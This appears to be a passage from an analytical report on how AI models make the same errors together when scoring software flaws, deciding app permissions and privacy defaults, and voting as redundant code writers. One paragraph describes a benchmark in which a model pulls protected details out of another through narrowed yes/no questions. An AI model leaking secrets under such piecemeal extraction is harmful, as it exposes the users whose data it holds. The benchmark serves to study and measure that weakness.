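Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six AI models the descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws published since 2019 and asked them for each flaw's eight CVSS components. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. The researchers left out the CVE identifiers because, in a smaller trial, the models had used them to recall published scores. A team that includes the identifier in its prompt may get the published score back and mistake it for an independent assessment.

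GPT-5 was the most accurate overall, with 79% of its component ratings correct on average. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 57%. But a severity score depends on all eight components. If GPT-5's errors on different components were unrelated, it would get all eight right for about 15% of flaws. The true figure could be higher, since a badly written description may cause several errors at once. On the "privileges required" component, GPT-5 was wrong for 28% of flaws, and the models often confused "none" with "low", the two answers in the guest-account example.

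The models also seemed to make many of the same mistakes. On availability, which measures whether an attack would stop a system from working, the six models' error rates ranged from 32% to 49%. If the errors were independent, the chance that all six were wrong would be

0.382 × 0.321 × 0.489 × 0.339 × 0.481 × 0.396 ≈ 0.0039,

or about 0.4%. The reported figure is 28.7%, more than 70 times this independence baseline.

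The 28.7% is questionable, though, because the same chart reports that all six models were wrong about attack complexity for 17.9% of flaws, while GPT-5, one of the six, was wrong for only 15.3%. These can't both be shares of all the flaws, since GPT-5 was wrong whenever all six were. The chart's percentages could instead be shares of the flaws that at least one model got wrong. If so, all six models were wrong about availability for at least 14% of all flaws, because Llama was wrong for 49%. That would still be about 36 times the baseline, but this explanation is only a guess.

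Combining the models' ratings gives better evidence that the models share errors. The researchers trained several methods, from weighted votes to small neural networks, to predict the right answer from all six models' ratings. On flaws set aside for testing, GPT-5 alone averaged 78.55% accuracy across the components, and using the best method for each component raised this to 79.54%. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for scope but only 0.3 for availability. The combinations should have corrected many more errors if the models had mostly been wrong about different flaws.

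### Shared blind spots, vague descriptions or bad answer keys

The models may agree on wrong answers because they reason alike, but Jafarikhah and colleagues largely blame the descriptions of the flaws. If a description doesn't include whether an attack would crash a program, a model has to guess, and different models may well make the same guess.

Data from Microsoft support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found 159 sets of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type of weakness and affected product. In 75 of these sets, Microsoft had given the flaws different CVSS ratings. Anyone who relies only on the description and always rates the same text the same way must get at least one flaw wrong in each of those 75 sets. Six models working this way could easily be wrong together.

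Knowledge of the product sometimes supplies what a flaw's description lacks. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, give the example of a flaw in Nextcloud, a file-sharing program. The report mentions only that files are synchronised, so it is unclear whether an attacker must be on the same machine or a nearby network, or could attack from anywhere on the internet. Once the scorer knows that Nextcloud shares files through the cloud, the internet is clearly the right answer, but a second model given only the same report would still have to guess.

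The evidence from Jafarikhah and colleagues' own test is weaker. Accuracy didn't noticeably improve with longer descriptions or more product names, and adding the type of weakness and the affected product made little difference. The researchers also asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified some flaws, and its answers cited missing information and ambiguous wording. A model's explanation of its own mistake may be a plausible story produced afterwards, so these answers are poor evidence about the cause.

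A shared habit could also produce many joint errors. Availability has three possible ratings, and the rarest is correct for about 22% of flaws. If all six models avoided that rating, they would all be wrong on those flaws, even when the descriptions were clear. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all the models did poorly on uncommon ratings. Avoiding the rarer rating seems especially likely for attack complexity, where "low" is correct for 84% of flaws and GPT-5 did less than one percentage point better than a scorer who always chose "low".

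The reference scores may be wrong too. Jafarikhah and colleagues treated the published CVE ratings as correct, although the NVD and other authorities often dispute them. When all six models contradict a published rating, they may sometimes be right. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to predict CVSS ratings and found that its accuracy depended on which authority's scores they tested it against. On flaws scored by the security company Wordfence, its accuracy on user interaction fell by about 40%.

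Models can share an error even when the reference score is sound. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses an example from the CVSS specification itself, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The specification rates scope as "unchanged" because Word and those files come under the same security authority. All eight models in the main study answered "changed", a mistake that neither a missing fact nor a disputed score can explain. GPT-4o's explanation was that the attack crossed from the application into the operating system, but this confuses the size of the damage with the security boundary that determines scope.

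Feng and colleagues also describe a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files but doesn't reveal any data. Every model that gave a usable rating put the confidentiality impact at "high", because an attacker might go on to take control of the machine and read its files. The NVD and the site that received the report both rated that impact "none" in their published scores.

Two models can also reach the same wrong answer in different ways. When Feng and colleagues asked for a final score as well as the components, DeepSeek-R1 and a large version of Llama both gave 9.8 for a set of ratings whose correct score was 10.0. DeepSeek-R1 used a value it recalled from an official calculator, while Llama invented a weight for scope. A team that compared the two models' scores would have found no disagreement to alert it to the error.

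All three causes probably contribute, but the data don't show how much each one does. Each needs a different response. If a description lacks a fact, someone has to find it, because a second model wouldn't have it either. If models misunderstand CVSS in the same way, a rule-based check or a trained analyst may catch the error. If the reference score is wrong, someone has to investigate the flaw before anyone can count the models' errors.

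### When models rate too many flaws as urgent

The guest-account mistake made a flaw look less serious than it was. In the studies that measured the direction of errors, models overstated a flaw's seriousness more often than they understated it.

Al Haddad and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on 384 real flaws, using the SSVC decision tree. Each model made about 41,500 assessments, across twelve prompt styles, three invented types of organisation and three repetitions. All four recommended too much urgency more often than too little. Gemini did best, with about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. The other three were too urgent more often than they were correct.

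The direction of these errors is only weak evidence of a tendency to exaggerate urgency, because the correct answer in the high-risk scenario was usually Track, the least urgent of the four. Any wrong answer on such a flaw is too urgent, so even a model that made random mistakes would appear to exaggerate. The reference data had no answers to the question about mission and wellbeing, so the researchers supplied their own for a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre.

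The bug-bounty study by Feng and colleagues, from October 2026, is less open to this objection. It used 240 reports from Huntr, a site where outside researchers earn money for reporting flaws. The company concerned and the person reporting the flaw agree on its CVSS rating. Half of the reports were High or Critical, so random mistakes would have included ratings that were too low as well as too high. The best combination of model and prompt gave the right severity level for 49.6% of reports, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium".

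The study tried 30 combinations of model and prompt. Every combination overestimated the score of at least 45.4% of reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. One combination also underestimated 47.9% of reports, so its errors must have been split about evenly between too high and too low. But the models almost never rated a report Low, and with an example in the prompt, none correctly identified more than one of the 25 Low reports.

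The way people write the reports probably contributes. Rewards usually rise with severity, so whoever reports a flaw has a reason to describe the worst that could happen. In the cases that Feng and colleagues examined closely, models treated outcomes that a flaw "could lead to" as though they had already happened, and assumed the worst when information was missing. NVD analysts sometimes make the same assumption, so models may have learned this habit partly from people. High scores are also easier to justify than low ones, because one plausible attack is enough for a high score, while a low score requires ruling out every worse attack.

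Over-rating flaws can delay repairs for real emergencies, because a team can make only so many urgent repairs. Suppose that 1,000 flaws arrive in a month, 50 of them are real emergencies, and the team can make 100 urgent repairs. Accurate ratings would let it fix all 50. If a model marks 450 flaws as urgent, including all 50 emergencies, and the team picks from them at random, it will fix about 11 emergencies, and the other 39 will wait while it repairs less urgent flaws.

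If a thousand teams all work through that list in the order of one model's scores, they all delay fixing the same emergencies, whereas with random picks the delayed emergencies would vary from team to team. Over-rating can therefore give attackers the same kind of opportunity as the guest-account slip, even if the model never rates an emergency too low.

If a model rated every flaw one point too high, the order would stay the same, and a team working down the list would lose nothing. Inflated scores cause problems when the model raises minor flaws more than serious ones, or when a fixed threshold turns higher scores into earlier deadlines. The disappearance of Low ratings suggests that the models in the bug-bounty study inflated scores unevenly. A buyer should therefore check both a model's average error and whether it keeps flaws in the right order.

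### How much applies to newer models

Most of these results come from models that leading developers had replaced by October 2026. Al Haddad and colleagues chose cheap models, mostly from 2024, and the newest models Jafarikhah and colleagues tested date from 2025. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, which are also old, scored flaws less accurately than an earlier system trained for the purpose. Current models with tools can look up a product or run code, which should prevent some of these errors.

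Feng and colleagues tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. One described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering a password. Opus 5.5, which had the CVSS specification and could run code, reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, although the report did not claim this. Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1, while the NVD had given it 3.5 and Huntr 8.1. The published scores differed on three of the four reports, so it is hard to judge the newer models' accuracy.

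The trial did suggest some improvement. Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly from its own component ratings, and a current leading model gave the right answer to the Word example, although it may have memorized this from the specification. When the prompt allowed "undetermined", both models used it for attack vector and privileges required in all three reports on software libraries. If a model also answered "undetermined" for the guest account, the team would have a question to investigate instead of a misleading 6.5. But four reports are too few to show how often newer models err, or how often they err together.

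Higher accuracy wouldn't necessarily make the remaining errors independent. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made most of their errors on the same passages in the test on financial documents described earlier. Their errors on software flaws would probably show some overlap too, especially where both models read the same incomplete description.

Tests on old flaws may also be a poor guide to how a model will handle new ones. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, found that three of the older models tended to do better on flaws published after their training data ended. The paper suggests that outdated and interim ratings in the training data made the models less accurate on earlier flaws. The two sets of flaws may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their descriptions. A buyer should therefore include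 recent flaws in any test.

### From wrong scores to real break-ins

The CVSS and SSVC tests compare models' ratings with reference ratings, so they measure only the first step towards harm, a wrong answer that several models give. A break-in follows only if teams act on that answer, the flaw stays unfixed for longer as a result, and an attacker exploits it in the meantime.

Two other studies come closer by checking scores against what attackers did. Koscinski and colleagues looked at Microsoft flaws that CISA later added to its catalogue. Fewer than 20% had received an EPSS estimate above 50% before they were listed, whereas CVSS tended to give these flaws higher scores. EPSS can still be useful for ranking, because when attackers use few flaws, one with a 10% chance of being used may deserve to be near the top of the list.

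Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 to estimate the chance that attackers would use each of 50,000 flaws within 30 days. A team that fixed only the 10% of flaws ranked highest would have covered about 20% of the flaws attackers used if it had followed GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7, about 35% with Gemini 2.5, and about 80% with EPSS. Empirical Security sells a competing model, and its co-founder Jay Jacobs helped develop EPSS, so an independent test would be more convincing.

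If those figures are roughly right, a team relying on any of the three models would have put off fixing most of the flaws that attackers used. That delay is closer to real harm than a wrong CVSS component, but the test doesn't show that a model's ranking led to any break-in. The results also don't include how many flaws all three models missed, which is the number that matters for teams that use different models.

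To establish harm, researchers would need repair records from many organisations, including which model each used, what it advised and whether anyone overruled it. They could then check whether a model's users were slower than other organisations to fix flaws that the model had underrated and attackers later used. They would also need to check how quickly users fixed the urgent flaws that the model rated correctly, because false alarms may have delayed those repairs.

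## Choosing between ease of use and privacy for many people

A model that answers a privacy question the same way for everybody can be wrong for many people, even if its facts are correct and its answer matches the majority's view. Two people who disagree about whether a weather app should know where they are may both be right, because one minds being tracked and the other doesn't. By contrast, if two security teams disagree about whether an attacker needs a login, they can check which team is right.

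### Factual errors and imposed preferences

Suppose a music app asks for a user's location, and an AI assistant grants the request because it wrongly assumes the app needs the location to play music. Anyone who knows the app can correct this factual error. Now suppose the assistant correctly determines that the app would use the location only to suggest nearby concerts, and grants the request because most people like such suggestions. If this user would rather miss the concerts than be tracked, the assistant has imposed other people's preference on her. Avoiding this requires more information about the user, not about the app.

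Averaging many independent estimates of a flaw's severity brings the result closer to the truth, but averaging people's attitudes to privacy gives a compromise that may suit few of them.

Models can make this kind of decision in at least three places. One is app permissions, such as whether an app may use the camera, contacts or location.

An assistant acting for somebody must also decide what personal information to disclose. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that wants a phone number to complete a booking. Most people would give it, but a user who has refused similar requests might not. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the permission systems on phones don't suit such assistants. Asking at installation is too early, because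 nobody yet knows what data a task will need, and asking each time would interrupt the user constantly.

Models also choose default settings when they design or write software. A developer who asks a model for a running app may not specify whether routes are public or whether tracking continues in the background. The model then has to choose, and every user starts with that setting unless the developer changes it. The evidence on models' privacy decisions comes from tests of permissions and disclosures, so applying it to default settings is partly conjecture.

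### One setting for a thousand users

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, and each gains 1 unit of convenience from sharing their location. The loss of privacy harms 700 of them by 0.5 units each and the other 300 by 3 units each. Sharing therefore leaves each of the 700 better off by 0.5 units and each of the 300 worse off by 2.

| Rule | Effect on the 700 | Effect on the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
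| Share for everyone | +350 | −600 | −250 |
| Share for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each user chooses, and 10% choose wrongly | +315 | −60 | +255 |
| Each user chooses correctly | +350 | 0 | +350 |

Because a majority vote ignores how much each person gains or loses, it would choose the worst of the four rules, sharing for everyone. A model that always shared would match 70% of users, yet it would do more harm than one that never shared and matched only 30%.

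Unlike the overloaded repair teams in the security example, these users don't make each other's losses worse. Each of the 300 loses 2 units however many others do, so the total loss is the same whether one model or ten cause it. Variety alone doesn't solve the problem. If half the products share location, half don't, and users get one or the other by chance, the expected total is −125. The total reaches +350 only if users find the product that suits them.

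### When one rule for everybody does better

The result depends on how many users strongly object to sharing. If they were 20% of users instead of 30%, the benefits and harms of sharing for everyone would be equal. Sharing for everyone would beat individual choice only if fewer than about 2.7% of users strongly objected, because the mistaken refusals among other users would then outweigh the harm to those who object.

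The example also assumes that choosing takes no time or attention. If this burden reduces each user's benefit by just over a quarter of a unit, letting users choose does worse than turning sharing off for everyone. A burden that large seems unlikely for setting up one app, but an assistant might ask about dozens of small disclosures a day, and each interruption could easily outweigh the benefit of the disclosure.

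People may also misjudge the risk. If both groups err equally often, individual choice remains better than no sharing until about 37% of users choose wrongly. However, one of the 300 who shares by mistake loses 2 units, while one of the 700 who refuses by mistake loses only 0.5. If the 700 still err 10% of the time, individual choice becomes worse than no sharing once more than 52.5% of the 300 share by mistake. That could happen if the app hides what it does with the data.

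Finally, comparing the totals means accepting that one person's convenience can make up for another's loss of privacy. Someone hiding from a violent former partner might rate their loss of privacy far above 3 units, and might reasonably object to the whole calculation.

### How one default adds up across products

The harm from a disclosure can also depend on what the recipient already knows. Suppose a city has a million residents. A fitness app reveals a user's neighbourhood, where 1 resident in 100 lives. A calendar app reveals her employer, who employs 1 in 200, and a pharmacy app reveals a medicine that 1 in 50 take. Each fact alone leaves at least 5,000 candidates. If the facts are unrelated and a data broker can link the three records, about one person would match all three. More people would match in practice, since many live near their work, but a fourth fact might well be enough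 to identify her.

Disclosures that are harmless separately can become harmful when someone links them. Suppose one of the 700 users who don't much mind sharing gets a net gain of 0.5 from each product she shares with, but loses 0.1 for every pair of records someone can link. Sharing with five products leaves her 1.5 units better off. With eleven she gains nothing, and with twenty she is 9 units worse off, because twenty records form 190 pairs. A model that evaluates each request separately would approve all twenty.

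Variety between products does help here, even if users never choose between them, because the harm grows faster than the number of disclosures. If only ten of the twenty products share data by default, the user ends up 0.5 units ahead instead of 9 behind.

There is some evidence that models overlook this kind of accumulation even within one conversation. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a user's private document, a task and a policy on what to keep secret. A second model then tried to extract the protected details. The models withheld 90% of those details on average when the second model asked for everything at once, but only 66% when it narrowed them down with yes/no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that each question looked harmless even though the answers together gave the secret away. Keeping track across twenty products would be harder, because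 no single product has a record of all the disclosures.

Models can also combine records from different parts of a person's life, though imperfectly. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on synthetic app histories for 150 people, with about 950 records per person covering clothing, food, housing and travel over 12 weeks. Of the 300 questions, 188 required evidence from at least two of these areas. The best model averaged 3.90 out of 5 for tailoring its answers to the person when it had the full history, and the best score was 4.07 when models were given only the relevant records. The researchers warn that stronger personalisation can weaken privacy protection. But the scores measure how well advice fitted the person, so they are only indirect evidence that a model could identify someone.

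When every product uses the same default, users also can't avoid it by switching products. In the 1,000-user example, suppose one rival product keeps location off, and the 300 users who mind a lot move to it, each losing 0.5 units by switching. The total rises from −250 to +200. Without such a rival, these users have to find and change the setting in each product they use. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about incentives suggests that some company would profit by offering them a better default. But users would have to notice the difference, and many people never look at their settings.

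### How often models match people's decisions

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, compared models with 307 smartphone users in the US and UK. Each participant wrote a short statement about their attitude to sharing information. They then decided whether well-known apps could use their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. In 84 tasks, they saw only the names of the app and the permission. Another 27 tasks described a situation:

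- 6 requests were essential to what the user was doing, such as using the camera for a video call.
- 6 were unnecessary, such as a request for the camera after the user had liked a post.
- 15 were discretionary, such as access to contacts so that the app could find friends.

On the 84 tasks without a situation, six models given no information about the individual users matched the majority's decision 75% to 89% of the time. But the majority was often small, with more than three-quarters of participants agreeing on only 38 of those tasks and only 4 of the 15 discretionary ones. Groschupp and colleagues also compared two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, with each person's own decisions across all the tasks. The models matched 66% and 67% of those decisions, respectively, though Mistral matched only 27% of one participant's.

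A less careful model can also score higher on agreement with the majority. Most participants refused four of the six unnecessary requests and allowed the other two. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, so they agreed with the majority on only four. Grok 3 refused three but agreed with the majority on five.

It is partly a matter of opinion whether the majority was mistaken about those two requests. In one, Airbnb asked for the user's location during a search for a trip three months away. The researchers saw no benefit to the user, so they expected a refusal. Some participants may have overlooked the lack of benefit, which would be a factual error. Others may have understood the request and not minded.

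The participants' answers are also an imperfect guide to what they want. The researchers had matching test decisions for 472 permissions that participants had granted on their own phones. In the test, participants allowed only 77% of these.

### What personalisation gained and what it cost

Groschupp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Mistral each participant's statement and had them decide again. Across all 14,682 decisions, the results were:

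| Result | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, personalised | Mistral, general | Mistral, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the user | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Allowed what the user refused | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Refused what the user allowed | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

Personalisation raised agreement by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, mainly by making the models more cautious. But it reduced security on unnecessary requests, where Mistral allowed what the user had refused in 8.8% of cases, up from 4.4% (about 86 of 981 decisions, up from 43). The researchers also warn that a model which follows a very permissive statement may grant access it would otherwise have refused.

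Individual results varied widely around the averages. Agreement rose by 55 points for one participant and fell by 33 for another. Among the ten whose agreement rose most, the researchers found strong, simple statements, such as a wish to grant every permission an app requests. Some of the ten whose agreement fell most had written a strong statement and then made choices that contradicted it.

A model's original tendency to allow or refuse requests can also persist after personalisation. In 31 of the tasks without a situation, more than two-thirds of participants refused permission. The general version of GPT-4o refused 28 of these and allowed three. Once personalised, it refused 91% of the time on those 28 tasks but only 35% of the time on the other three. On the Airbnb request, personalised GPT-4o refused for 88% of participants and personalised Mistral for 11%, although both used the same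 kind of statements. Companies that personalise the same base model may therefore still give their customers much the same answers.

The researchers also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. Where the model and the participant had disagreed over whether to allow access, 49% of responses then favoured the model. The figure was 60% when the model had refused something the participant allowed, and 27% when it had allowed something the participant refused. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate sound reasons from persuasive ones. If one model persuaded millions of users to adopt its leaning, it would match their preferences well in later surveys.

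A person's earlier decisions may be a better guide than a general statement. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in a range of imagined situations. Their system predicted each person's further decisions from that person's earlier ones and those of similar users. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% when it had no history for the person. History from one to four queries improved accuracy by 10.8%. Groschupp and colleagues used different tasks, so their 70% isn't directly comparable with this 85.1%. Wu and colleagues also found that people often granted too much access or too little, and a system that predicts their choices will reproduce those mistakes.

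Flemings and colleagues use past decisions more strictly. Their system, ARIEL, approves a request only if an earlier approval logically implies it. Suppose a user let an assistant give a bank her full social security number to open an account. ARIEL can then approve sharing part of the number with the same bank for the same purpose, since this reveals less. If no earlier decision settles a request, ARIEL asks the user.

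For requests that users would approve, ARIEL reduced errors by up to 40.6% compared with a model that only read the past decisions. The error measure includes both missed approvals and wrong ones. ARIEL remained effective with as few as 20 past decisions. Its reasoning is easy to check, but if giving the bank the full number was a mistake, ARIEL will still use it as a precedent.

### One common leaning or several

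Zheng and colleagues found that models vary widely in how they handle privacy, so changing supplier could make a difference. They scored each model on the share of protected details it withheld and the share of useful details it passed on to complete the task.

| Model | Protected details withheld | Useful details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99% | 89% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 99% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89% | 53% |
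| Gemma-4-E2B | 72% | 88% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 49% | 81% |

Even the two GLM models, both from one developer, differed greatly in how much useful information they shared. Many of the small models that people can run on their own devices leaked a lot, which is awkward for users who choose them to keep their data away from large companies.

The user's policy told the models what to protect, so a leak shows a failure to follow instructions under pressure, not a preference. Withholding useful details is better evidence of a leaning towards caution, since the task called for those details. The leading models all withheld more than 99% of the protected details, so they were alike in a way every user would want. They might differ more without a policy.

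*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at how models weigh a user's interests when nobody has stated a preference. It had six models decide for a user who could earn money by putting up with some inconvenience, and varied the payment to find the amount each model accepted half the time. For an extra hour's wait before an appointment, that amount was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a five-kilometre walk, it ranged from €1.64 for Llama 3.3 to €22.25 for GPT-4o.

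Wording also changed the prices, in different directions for different models. When the user described the hour's wait in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Llama's price was €0.96 in English, but the model refused even €1,000 when the researchers asked in Chinese. A company could change the price its assistant puts on customers' time just by translating the prompt.

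Although the models valued an hour differently, every model tended, in at least one of the four scenarios, to reject or undervalue money that came with no inconvenience, such as a payment for waiting zero minutes. Cedro and colleagues compare this oddity to people's suspicion of free offers. All six models are old, and the study concerned money and comfort, so it is only suggestive about privacy.

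These differences and the models' disagreement over the unnecessary permission requests are evidence against a single industry-wide bias. But two of the models often gave the same answers. On the 84 tasks without a situation, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority 89% of the time and Grok 3 agreed with it 88% of the time, so they must have agreed with each other on at least 77% of the tasks. Someone with unusual preferences could switch from one to the other and notice little change.

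A shared tendency to follow the majority would be hard to detect with tests that use the majority as the standard, and it would do the most harm to people like the 300 users in the example.

### Protective defaults and individual choice

The best argument for a protective default is that many people never change a setting. Suppose that 40% of the users whom a default doesn't suit change it. If location sharing starts off, 280 of the 700 turn it on, for a total of +140. If it starts on, 120 of the 300 turn it off, but the other 180 lose 360 units between them, and the total is −10. The protective default's errors are also easier to undo. A user who misses a feature can turn sharing on tomorrow, but no one can recall a location history that a broker has already bought.

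Some laws require protective defaults. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so it still applies if a model wrote the software. The UK's code for online services that children are likely to use tells providers to keep location tracking off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. Neither rule stops an adult from turning a feature on. Such rules also make defaults more uniform, but people can debate and amend them, whereas a coding model may produce a default that nobody chose.

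Protective rules also have a drawback, because refusing everything deprives the 700 users of something they want. Groschupp and colleagues had personalised GPT-4o allow a request only when it was completely certain, but let it refuse with much less certainty. It then decided 64% of requests without asking the user and never allowed anything the user had refused. But in 30% of those decisions, it refused something the user had allowed. A company that judged such a system only by its security record would miss these unwanted refusals.

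Giving people more control has limits as well. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 450 people, giving users more control didn't necessarily make them feel more in control. Asking fewer, better-chosen questions may work better than asking about everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares having users approve every action with review by a model and with rules that users write in advance. In its simulated day of 18 actions, the reviewing model allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. This would remove nearly half the questions, though one simulated day is a small test.

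Much of the disagreement disappears if organisations handle different kinds of request differently. A video call needs the camera, so asking each user to decide again achieves little. Refusing for every user is reasonable when a request has no apparent connection to what the user is doing, provided that anyone who wants to share can override the refusal. Individual choice matters most for discretionary requests, which made up 15 of the 27 situations that Groschupp and colleagues described. For those, an organisation could start with sharing off, learn from the user's decisions, and ask when those decisions don't make the user's preference clear. It would also need to consider what the user has already disclosed elsewhere, since the twenty harmless disclosures became a profile because each request was approved on its own merits.

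## Combining different models, methods and evidence

A second source can correct a model's factual errors, such as the missed guest account, but only where it doesn't make the same mistake. An organisation can get a second answer by running its model again, buying a model from another company, training models to differ, or checking evidence that the first model wasn't given. The cheaper options usually remove less of the shared error.

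### What a three-way vote can gain

Suppose three sources each misjudge 5% of flaw reports, and the organisation follows the majority. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125% of reports, and all three are wrong on 0.05³ = 0.0125%. The majority is therefore wrong on 0.725% of reports, about a seventh of the error rate for one source.

Now suppose that all three sources get the same 3% of reports wrong, perhaps because the first page is misleading. The vote will also get those reports wrong, and adding voters with the same weakness won't help. Other errors make up the remaining two percentage points of each source's error rate. If those errors are independent, the vote corrects nearly all of them, and its total error rate is 3.12%. The organisation gets 44% of the improvement that fully independent sources would have given it.

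The options therefore differ mainly in which shared errors they can remove:

| What varies | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or prompts of one model | Chance mistakes in a single run | The model's habits and gaps in knowledge | More computing |
| Models from different providers | Habits peculiar to one model | Gaps in common training data, facts missing from the report | More contracts and testing |
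| Models trained on separate data | Accidents of one training set | Anything missing from all the data | More data, or less accurate models |
| Rules, attack records, program tests, local knowledge | Misread or missing facts, in the cases they cover | Errors outside that coverage | Building the checks, staff time |

### Separate programs that fail together

Software engineers have experimented with such votes for decades. In *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer most of them give. Every version costs about as much as the first, so engineers have mostly used the method in safety-critical systems.

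In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Independent failures would have coincided about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

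The first shared mistakes the researchers identified all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such faults.

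Voting still helped a great deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that three-program votes on the 1986 data failed on average 19 times less often than single programs, or 11 times less often when the worst program was excluded. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, votes would have failed more than 600 times less often. In another experiment, with 20 programs, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the simulated state of the sensors. A buyer can't assume that a figure from one system will apply to another. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can establish that programs fail independently.

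Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They asked 23 models in five coding tools to write one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trial cases and went on to a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131.

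Much of that drop comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and so accounts for 218 of the single-program average of 387. The reported totals fit a pattern in which 18 other programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs fails on all 419 if it includes at least two of those 18, as 31% of the possible trios do, which gives the average of 131. Without the bad program, a single program would average about 173 failures and a vote about 136, by the same arithmetic. Voting therefore removes almost all the errors that only the bad program makes, but reduces the rest by only about a fifth.

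More testing could have caught the bad program with less effort. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has roughly a 12% chance of passing 200 random trials, but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

Testing random inputs is less effective against the shared failures because they are much rarer. Most of them occurred because the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If two points are 10 units apart and the third is 1 unit off the midpoint between them, a circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several coding tools.

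### Another run, another prompt or another provider

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of programs. They gave 224 programming problems to 12 models, using five languages and three prompt styles: a direct request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

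By their measure, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model, 37% when they were all in one language, and 42% when they all came from one style of prompt, so varying the prompt contributed very little.

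This seems to conflict with the experiment by Begin and colleagues, in which different roles in the prompt made copies of a model err together less often. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A role such as "sceptic" could change which of two statements a model believes, whereas a request for unconventional code may not correct its misunderstanding of the problem. Varying prompts takes little effort, so an organisation can reasonably try it, but it should measure the result on its own cases.

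Repeating a run can help more in a search, where only one run has to find the flaw, than in a vote, where two runs out of three have to be right. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare's account of its system for finding software flaws, reports that a single run found only about half the flaws that several runs found together. But repetition can only recover flaws that a model misses by chance, and Cloudflare's early single runs tended to find the simpler flaws.

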